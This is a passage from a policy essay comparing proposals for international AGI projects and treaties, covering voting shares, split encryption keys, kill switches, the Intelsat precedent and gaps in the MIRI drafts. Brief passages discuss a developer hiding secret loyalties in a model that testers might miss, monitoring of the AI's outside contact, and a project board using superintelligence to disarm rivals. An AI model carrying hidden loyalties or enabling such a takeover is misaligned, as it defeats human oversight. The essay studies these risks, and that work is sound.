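When MacAskill posted the design online, one reader called it a permanent world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The reader mistakenly thought those five had 67% of the votes, which is the total for all nine founders, but was right to complain that most of the world would have almost no say. MacAskill concedes that the arrangement is unjust to most people and defends it as perhaps the only one the United States would accept.

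### Splitting the weights among several countries

The Forethought project would encrypt the model's weights so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret, such as an encryption key, among several holders.

In a simple version, any two of three people can recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. A person with one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. A system that requires six of nine holders replaces the line with a curve that takes six points to determine.

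This method protects a stored model better than a running one. Chips need the decrypted weights to do their calculations, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Some chips can keep data encrypted while they work, but a government that controls the building has many chances to attack them.

The company that trains the model is another weak point. The project would hire one or more firms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and their engineers would presumably handle the weights before anyone split them. The founders could require the company to train the model only on chips they had all inspected, with staff from several countries present.

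### Rules on what the AI may do

The founding convention of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. A joint AI project could copy the military ban, but publishing all its results could help others build dangerous AI.

Forethought's draft includes a promise to countries in good standing that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty or to persecute people. Members are also to limit the instructions that shape the model's character, so that it isn't loyal to any single country or person. This limit directly addresses the danger of a secretly obedient AI, but testers might not detect a loyalty that a skilled developer had hidden.

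The Oxford blueprint takes the opposite approach to CERN on military work, since it lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members. Countries outside the partnership would have reason to worry about those capabilities, even if the members governed the partnership fairly among themselves.

The IOCCR could use advanced AI only to make AI safe, strengthen defences and pursue other specific purposes for a limited time. "Defence" could cover a lot, including finding flaws in a country's power grid so that engineers can fix them. A model that does this has also found ways to attack the grid. Under the strategy, all contact between the AI and the outside world would be monitored, which would help if officials from several member states could read the records themselves. If the IOCCR's leaders were the only people who could read the records, they could hide their own misuse.

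### Who can switch it off

MAGIC would stop building more capable models if it couldn't prove they were safe, but MAGIC itself would judge the proof. The other designs that include an off switch give control of it to member states.

In the Forethought project, leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If any one of them could use the switches, the United States couldn't simply take over the data centres after building AGI. But New Zealand, for example, could also threaten to shut down the project in a dispute about farm exports. MacAskill doubts that the United States would agree to this, and mentions a version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. In that version, the American chips would keep running even if the other founders destroyed theirs.

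Triggering the IOCCR's off-switches would take about 30% of its members, though the strategy's author would consider a higher figure, possibly more than half. At 30%, three countries in a group of nine could stop the AI. This would keep one country from blackmailing the rest and a majority from protecting a dangerous project. A large enough minority could also vote for a pause against the leadership's wishes.

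If the switches failed, the few military powers with suitable weapons could bomb the data centres as a last resort. The strategy would place the centres far from cities to limit deaths, but an attack on a nuclear-armed country's territory could start a nuclear war. The author is uncertain whether the whole approach would do more good than harm.

Switches also can't stop copied weights from running on other chips. Abecassis and colleagues cite data from October 2025 that put AI computing power in the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, against 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. The American government could copy the project's model and run it on private companies' chips, which its allies' switches would not control. To learn of the copying in time to prevent it, the allies would need their own inspectors at every site that held decrypted weights.

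### How Intelsat reduced American control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its project on Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to the paper, the United States could have built the network alone but wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War.

The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964. It based votes on expected use, measured mainly by international telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1% and the guaranteed minimum at 50.5%. The first figure is probably a slip for about 61%, because new members could take up to 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. That would have reduced 60.1% to just under half, which is below the guaranteed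 minimum.

The United States had a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were needed. For certain decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days, so Europe could delay them but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

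COMSAT, a private company the American government had created for the purpose, managed the system. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The 1964 agreement also obliged the United States to call talks on permanent terms. The talks began in 1969 and produced an agreement that opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. The new agreement capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system. It created an assembly with one vote per country and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. It also let members set up separate regional systems, which the 1964 terms had ruled out. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables.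 Its members privatised it in 2001.

CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, are the other common models. At CERN each member has one vote, and a majority usually decides. At ITER the EU has 45.6% of the votes, while China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States have 9.1% each, according to Forethought's survey of voting rules. ITER's members must agree unanimously to set the budget, choose the Director-General or admit new members. ITER shows that rivals can build expensive technology together, and Russia has remained a member even after invading Ukraine. But neither CERN nor ITER operates a machine that would threaten a government that loses a vote.

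### Whether the bargain would work for AI

The United States accepted a smaller share of the vote in 1971. It had negotiated expecting its technical lead to shrink. In 1964 its negotiators had tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible, because everyone expected Europe to have a stronger position later. Losing votes also did the United States little harm, since nobody could use a telephone satellite to take over another country.

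An AI lead might grow instead, because AI can do AI research. If one country's research moves s times as fast as everyone else's,

lead after t years = initial lead + (s − 1) × t

The Forethought draft allows up to five years after AGI arrives to agree on permanent terms. In that time, a country that starts one year ahead and works three times as fast would extend its lead to eleven years. If the United States had taken control of the AI by then, it would have little reason to accept less than 52% of the votes. Forethought acknowledges that as American dominance grows, the United States could become less willing to trade later influence for early control. Forethought also leaves open whether members could enforce any promise against a country with a decisive advantage.

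The draft doesn't cover what happens if talks on new terms fail, so the old terms would presumably continue. It also doesn't specify who appoints the experts who may have to decide whether AGI has arrived. If appointing them counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could choose them and delay the talks.

MacAskill now thinks the speed-up from AI research may be milder than he first expected. That would make the Intelsat bargain more likely to hold, but it would also make the project less necessary. He gives the milder speed-up as one reason for his growing doubts about having an international project at all.

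America's allies would have the most bargaining power at the start. The United States relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips, whereas it did not depend on its allies' technology for satellites. The allies could lose this leverage once the United States has its own factories or enough chips. They should settle the terms for later stages before the project begins, instead of relying on a promise to negotiate them.

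For example, the treaty could cut the American share to 40% on a fixed date. It could also make the encryption keys expire on that date unless six founders renewed them, so that the United States would lose access to the AI if it refused to comply. This would fail if the United States had already copied the weights. A shutdown could also let a country outside the project take the lead, which the founders might fear more than American control.

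### One project or several

People who want a single project mainly want to end the race. A developer without close competitors can stop for six months to investigate a dangerous result. One set of model weights is also easier to guard than ten. MacAskill thinks the ability to pause, even for a few months at a time, could be very valuable.

The main objection to a single project is that whoever captured it would have no rival strong enough to resist them. The project might also pursue a mistaken approach to safety for years. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative to a single site.

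More laboratories also mean more chances for theft. If each has a 3% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 3% with one laboratory and about 22% with eight. The chance that someone captures all eight is much smaller, provided they are in different countries and have separate leaders. But capturing one might be enough if it was well ahead of the others, so the network would protect its members only if the laboratories stayed close in ability.

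Keeping several laboratories at the frontier would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most advanced computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. The partnership they propose would compete with the American and Chinese developers, so it would protect its members from dependence on those countries but would not end the race. It could also give members more influence in later negotiations on a limit.

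*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two superpowers back a single laboratory. This would address the most dangerous rivalry, and each country would have a strong reason to watch the other. But other countries would have little protection if the two agreed to use the AI for their own benefit.

Private development carries a similar danger. One reader of MacAskill's proposal argued that a single company could pull ahead, and that the heads of the leading companies may have more in common than the leaders of nine countries do. This is a good argument against assuming that many companies will keep each other in check, but it doesn't show that governments would be safer owners, since they also have armies and police.

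The best compromise is probably several laboratories that share safety research and send inspectors to test one another's models. This would lower the risk of capture, but the laboratories would race one another unless they agreed on a common limit.

### Whether any body should be exempt from the ban

Scher and colleagues would not set up a joint project during their halt, whereas MAGIC's designers would exempt MAGIC from the ban.

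A critic of the 2023 proposals argued that such an exemption defeats the purpose of a ban. If nobody knows how to control very advanced AI, an international laboratory doesn't either, and physical security won't help if the AI itself is the danger. If the limit is low enough to exceed safely, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects, and if it's high enough that exceeding it might be fatal, MAGIC shouldn't exceed it either. The critic also thought governments would accept a rule with no exceptions more easily than one that let a favoured group build what they couldn't.

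Hausenloy and colleagues' plan contains a partial answer. MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. It would expand their abilities slowly and stop whenever it lacked that proof. Without competitors, it could wait for years. Researchers also need some way to learn when a permanent ban can end, and experiments on small models may not reveal how larger ones behave.

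This answer depends on MAGIC's willingness to stop. Its leaders would have the world's best researchers, a monopoly and possibly the prospect of enormous income, and they would decide whether their own evidence of safety was good enough. They might sincerely persuade themselves that it was. Nobody has yet shown how to prove that a highly capable model is safe, so the standard would leave a lot of room for judgement.

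An exemption would be easier to defend if a separate body had to approve each increase in capability and MAGIC's staff had no vote on it. Member states could also require a vote before each large training run and let a minority block the run. These rules would reduce the danger of abuse, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the first serious mistake could kill everyone. That person would want MAGIC to do only research below the limit until the evidence is much stronger.

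## Judging whether the drafts neglect abuse by the body they create

A few sentences would be enough to add an outside approver to MAGIC or an auditor to either MIRI draft. Leaving out such a clause is neglect only if the authors overlooked the danger. They may instead have left the details to negotiators or decided that the safeguard's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

### Marking what each draft contains

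In the table, a safeguard counts as a worked procedure if the text says who acts, when they may act and how they decide. It counts as a bare mention if the text names the protection but leaves out something officials would need to use it. For the shorter texts, the table lists only the safeguards that matter most for the powers those texts grant.

| Text | Worked procedure | Bare mention | Absent |
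|---|---|---|---|
| September MIRI draft | Council votes, funding shares, withdrawal, secrecy of declared training runs | Dismissal of the head, secrecy in challenge inspections, review conferences, a neutral court (in the notes only) | Staff independence, audit, limits on suspension, expiry of standing powers |
| November MIRI draft | Council votes, withdrawal, secrecy of declared training runs (largely undone by Article X) | The same as September, plus funding shares | The same as September, plus votes for other members |
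| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Withdrawal | Negotiation of disputes, yearly review | All rules for the future agency |
| IAIGO | Assembly votes, funding, outside audit, appeals against penalties | Conflict-of-interest rules, watchdog, cap on voting blocs | Suspension of a member state |
| CIGI framework convention | None | Representative council, dispute settlement | Funding rules |
| MAGIC | None | Funding by members | Board, voting rule, audit |
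| Forethought's joint project | Votes, split encryption keys, deadline for new terms | Bans on persecution and secret loyalties | Fallback if talks on new terms fail |
| *A Narrow Path* (executive summary) | None | Tribunal | Votes, staff rules, funding |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None | Division of power among national institutes | Rule for institutes that disagree |

Adding up the entries would be misleading, because a fully specified procedure can still be a bad one. For example, the November council's voting rule is clear, but only the United States and China get a vote.

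Some gaps also matter more than others. The lack of an independent judge is serious in the MIRI drafts because they let a council take away a country's AI chips.

The drafters' sources also matter. The MIRI team left out protections that were in the texts it copied, such as the IAEA's ban on passing secrets to other governments. Lack of space doesn't explain these omissions, so the drafters either missed the protections or rejected them. Their notes give no reasons for rejecting them.

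### How the MIRI drafters answer the objection

Scher and colleagues list authoritarian abuse among the drawbacks of their plan, since someone could misuse its centralised data centres, its monitoring of training runs and its tracking of researchers. But they think the present course is much worse. They expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company could control it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might have unrivalled economic and military power. In their view, a halt would give the world time to set up institutions that could cope.

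This comparison fits badly with the rest of their argument. Superintelligence gives its owners such power only if they can control it, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to learn how. Suppose the first developers have a 10% chance of keeping control, and a 50% chance of then using it to rule everyone else. The present course would carry a 5% risk of dictatorship. If an international agency had a 0.2% chance each year of turning into something similar, the risk over a thirty-year halt would be:

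1 − 0.998^30 ≈ 5.8%

I made these numbers up, but they show that a long halt with weak safeguards could be about as likely to end in tyranny as the race it replaces. The drafters would still prefer the halt, because in the other 90% of cases the race might kill everyone. Their case therefore depends much more on the risk of extinction than on that of dictatorship.

They also point out that governments already have many of these powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. But people can challenge those powers in court. In their footnotes, the drafters mention *United States v. The Progressive*, a 1979 case in which the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine defended itself before a judge, and the government eventually dropped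 the case. Under the MIRI agreement, a researcher could perhaps sue the national authority that enforced a research ban, but no court could review the agency's decision to impose it.

The answer is almost unchanged in the 2026 conference version of the paper. Scher and colleagues also cite a public statement there with tens of thousands of signatures, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in". Their agreement gives the public no part in deciding when that condition is met.

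When Scher and colleagues released the report, they promised follow-up posts on the threat of authoritarianism and on how their proposal compares with other international arrangements. One follow-up, by Abecassis, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison helps explain why two rivals might cooperate, but allies usually keep their own armies. In 1966 France left NATO's joint military command, told American troops to leave and kept its nuclear weapons, but a country that left the MIRI agreement would have to give up its AI chips.

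### Which of the suggested safeguards the articles contain

Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency as ways to prevent misuse. They offer these for cases where "domestic implementation expands the government's power", so they have in mind misuse by a government policing its own citizens, not misuse by the agency. The articles still contain parts of all three safeguards.

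The agreement does best at keeping the agency's authority narrow. Article VIII sets fairly precise limits on the research ban and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. But Article IV gives the agency broader control, because any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the agency's list. A climate scientist who invented a harmless way to train a weather model could not use it in a run that large until the staff approved it, even though Article VIII encourages her research.

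The November version also treats individual researchers more leniently. The September text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would let the agency monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who had worked on restricted topics. The November version no longer includes their whereabouts. The September notes suggest modeling penalties on a 1946 American law that allowed the death penalty for some leaks of nuclear secrets. The November notes mention that law's fines and prison terms, and refer to harsher punishments more cautiously. These changes help researchers but don't protect member states from the agency.

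The clearest duty to inform the public requires a state that attacks a forbidden AI project to publish a statement of its aims. Article XIII lets the agency release detailed results of its model tests, but only if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A Director-General who found that the council was favouring American companies could not use that article to publish the evidence. Most information flows from the members to the agency, and from the agency to the United States and China.

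The controls are only weakly multilateral, because the other members' rights don't let them overrule the United States and China, even if all of them agree. These members send representatives to the research division and must approve the inspectors who visit their own sites in a challenge inspection. They may also oversee American or Chinese officials' interviews with their researchers. This could protect a researcher from foreign agents, but having an official from her own country in the room might also frighten a researcher who wanted to report her government.

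### What other authors fear

Most of the other authors worry about threats from outside the body's leadership. Christoph is concerned mainly with companies, Hausenloy and colleagues with thieves, and *A Narrow Path* with rivalry between states. The strategy behind the IOCCR is the main exception. It treats tyranny by the central body as one of the chief dangers, and partly for that reason gives member states the means to shut down the body's computing.

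Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to build AGI might become the government of the world without anyone planning it. The project would have to decide whose instructions the AI followed, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that could disarm other countries and stop rival projects. Everyone else would have only as much power as the board chose to give them. The note presents its recommendations as weakly held, and the argument works only if progress is very fast, lasts a long time and stays concentrated in one project.

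Forethought would put several governments in charge of the project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. But it expects a multilateral project to be harder for outsiders to restrain than a national one, because the members would have more combined military power, might control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong rivals outside. Bringing in more governments therefore makes it harder for one leader to seize the project, but gives more power to anyone who succeeds.

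The note also recommends fixing each country's share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country could create huge numbers of digital citizens after AGI and outvote everyone else. Christoph's design, which gives some countries extra votes for population, would be vulnerable to this.

The note favours a coalition of democracies over a project governed by all countries. It argues that the United States would probably refuse to share control with the whole world, and that most of the gain comes from avoiding a single ruler. By its reasoning, going from one person in charge to 100 million people with representation multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Counting in multiples is misleading here because it makes the billions of excluded people look like a small remainder,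 even though they would have as much to lose as anyone in the founding countries.

Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% thought so. That is still nearly a third, and citizens' survey answers are weak evidence of how their governments would behave on a board.

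The note disagrees with the MIRI team about what would happen without an agreement. It considers a private company the kind of developer least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's own government could watch it and take it over by force. On this view, the likely alternative to an international agreement is a hurried national project rather than rule by a handful of executives. A national project might be better or worse than company rule, but anyone who defends the MIRI agreement as the lesser danger should compare it with a national project too.

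### What the MIRI drafts borrowed

Each article of the MIRI texts except the definitions has notes on precedent. The drafters drew unevenly on the three organisations used for comparison here, according to a hand count of the full texts, excluding reference lists.

| Organisation | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 25 mentions | About 19 mentions |
| WTO | One footnote | One footnote |
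| EU | Two passages | One passage |

Neither draft uses the WTO's binding rulings or the EU's court as a model. The WTO appears only as the successor to GATT, in a footnote about treaties of unlimited duration that ended anyway. The EU is mentioned for protecting whistleblowers under the AI Act, and the September text also lists it as a party to the Iran nuclear deal.

Even the IAEA serves mostly as a model for catching cheats. The nineteen mentions of it in the November text deal largely with inspections, cameras, tracking equipment and the use of intelligence. Only about three concern limits on what an agency may do with the information it collects. One of those seems to be a slip, since it refers to the IAEA where the drafters must mean their own agency. Another points out that the IAEA's confidentiality rule hasn't stopped it from publishing detailed reports. None of the nineteen concerns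 arbitration, outside audits or the ban on staff taking instructions from governments. Most of the extra mentions in the September text deal with the council's membership and voting, and became unnecessary when the drafters replaced that council with a two-country one.

Most of the other precedents are arms control treaties, from the 1922 limits on warships to the ban on blinding lasers. These are sensible models for counting and inspecting dangerous equipment. But the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union created no strong agency, so they offer few models for restraining one.

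In the November text, Scher and colleagues write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Even this modest claim is too strong for some of their clauses. Governments accepted IAEA inspections together with a rule that kept the results from other governments, so their consent is not evidence that they would accept inspections without that rule.

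In the September version, the drafters admitted that they lacked expertise in international law. They removed this admission from the November version but still asked for expert review. An expert in the law of international organisations would probably have noticed the missing staff rules quickly.

### What critics and war games have tested

Critics have focused more on whether an AI agreement would hold together than on whether its leaders would abuse it. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, for example, concentrates on countries that leave. Finke comes closer to the question of abuse, warning that some people might pay to prolong the restrictions.

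The online discussion of the November agreement followed the same pattern, with participants arguing mainly about how long a halt should last and whether researchers should use more capable AI to work on safety. One participant, who had helped run several war games in which a similar arrangement often broke down, wanted to make leaving harder. Harder exit would help against a country that left to race ahead, but it would also trap members in an agency that mistreated them. Testing an agreement against countries leaving can therefore lead designers to make members more vulnerable to abuse by the agency.

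A few comments touched on abuse. One reader warned that governments less worried about AI might see the agreement as a power grab. Another said the research ban amounted to a committee deciding what counts as AGI research and banning it. A member of the MIRI team replied that they didn't have "good answers" about the details of that article and might spend a couple of months on it.

A war game about abuse would need different roles. One player could be a Director-General with secret instructions from a government, and another could be a small country with evidence that the agency was delaying that country's training runs to help a competitor. The organisers could see whether anyone outside the council was able to stop the abuse before the small country's company went bankrupt. Such a game would cost little and would probably expose the gap in the MIRI complaints procedure, which covers only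 complaints against other members.

### Whether the gaps are excusable

One defence of these texts is that they are sketches, and governments will add safeguards when they negotiate. The history of the IAEA partly supports this. The United States first discussed a draft of the agency's Statute with a small group of mostly Western countries in 1955. The talks then widened to include the Soviet Union, India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia, and the larger group rewrote the rules for the Board. A conference of 81 countries approved the final text in 1956.

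The November agreement would probably develop differently. Scher and colleagues sketch a path in which the United States and China begin by voluntarily exchanging information, test verification methods together and lead the negotiations. The two governments would have little reason to add protections against themselves. Other countries could ask for changes before joining, but the text would be nearly finished, and they would be bargaining with the two governments that could cut off their supply of chips.

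The order of the stages is also a problem, because the full agreement takes effect in stage four and "avoiding concentration of power" doesn't appear until stage five, on a list of problems for the world to work on before it builds superintelligence. Members must move their larger clusters of chips into monitored sites within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. By the time anyone had worked out how to restrain the agency, it would already be monitoring most of the world's AI hardware, and the two countries that benefited could block any amendment. The list of steps that governments could take today covers chip tracking, hotlines and trials of verification methods, but doesn't include preparing rules for the agency's own conduct.

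The gradual approach does have the advantage that countries could see how inspectors treated confidential data in a voluntary trial before accepting binding inspections. The trial would be more useful if it included a few countries with no seat on the council, since they are the most likely to be mistreated.

The great powers will use their vetoes to restrain the agency when it threatens their own interests, so the vetoes are only a partial defence of the drafts. The September notes acknowledge that countries might doubt the agency's independence from "the controlling influence of its most powerful member(s)". As an alternative, the notes suggest leaving verification to individual states, and the November draft largely does so. The United States and China then don't have to trust an international agency, but the problem gets worse for every other country because the most powerful members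 are formally in charge.

The September notes on monitoring warn that treating data centres differently could seem unfair, "especially if the decision making around these processes is unbalanced". The November notes keep the fairness warning but drop the clause about unbalanced decision making, even though two countries make the decisions in that version.

The most serious defence is that extinction would be far worse than an abusive agency. This shows that a flawed agreement could be better than none. It doesn't show that a flawed agreement is better than the same agreement with an auditor. A safeguard is worth adding if

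a × B > e × E

where a is the reduction in the chance of serious abuse, B is how bad that abuse would be, e is any increase in the chance of extinction, and E is how bad extinction would be. Suppose extinction is twenty times as bad as lasting abuse, and a safeguard cuts the chance of abuse by ten percentage points. It is worth adding unless it raises the chance of extinction by more than half a point. Someone who considers extinction a thousand times worse should accept an increase of only a hundredth of a point.

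Many of the missing safeguards would pass even that stricter test. Hiding a data centre would be no easier if the agency had outside audits, banned its inspectors from taking orders from their home governments, or prohibited the use of a Japanese company's data for American commercial advantage. Such safeguards could even reduce the chance of extinction, because countries that trust the agency are more likely to join it and let its inspectors in.

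MAGIC and the CIGI convention are early proposals, so their gaps are mostly excusable, though MAGIC should have considered more carefully who would control a monopoly on the most powerful AI. The MIRI team can also defend leaving out a court with the power to stop a military strike, since the United States and China would probably refuse to sign a treaty that included one. But it neglected less demanding protections. For example, its draft has no rule to stop the head of the agency from owning shares in the company that makes the chips, though it has detailed rules for finding a hidden cluster of seventeen of them.
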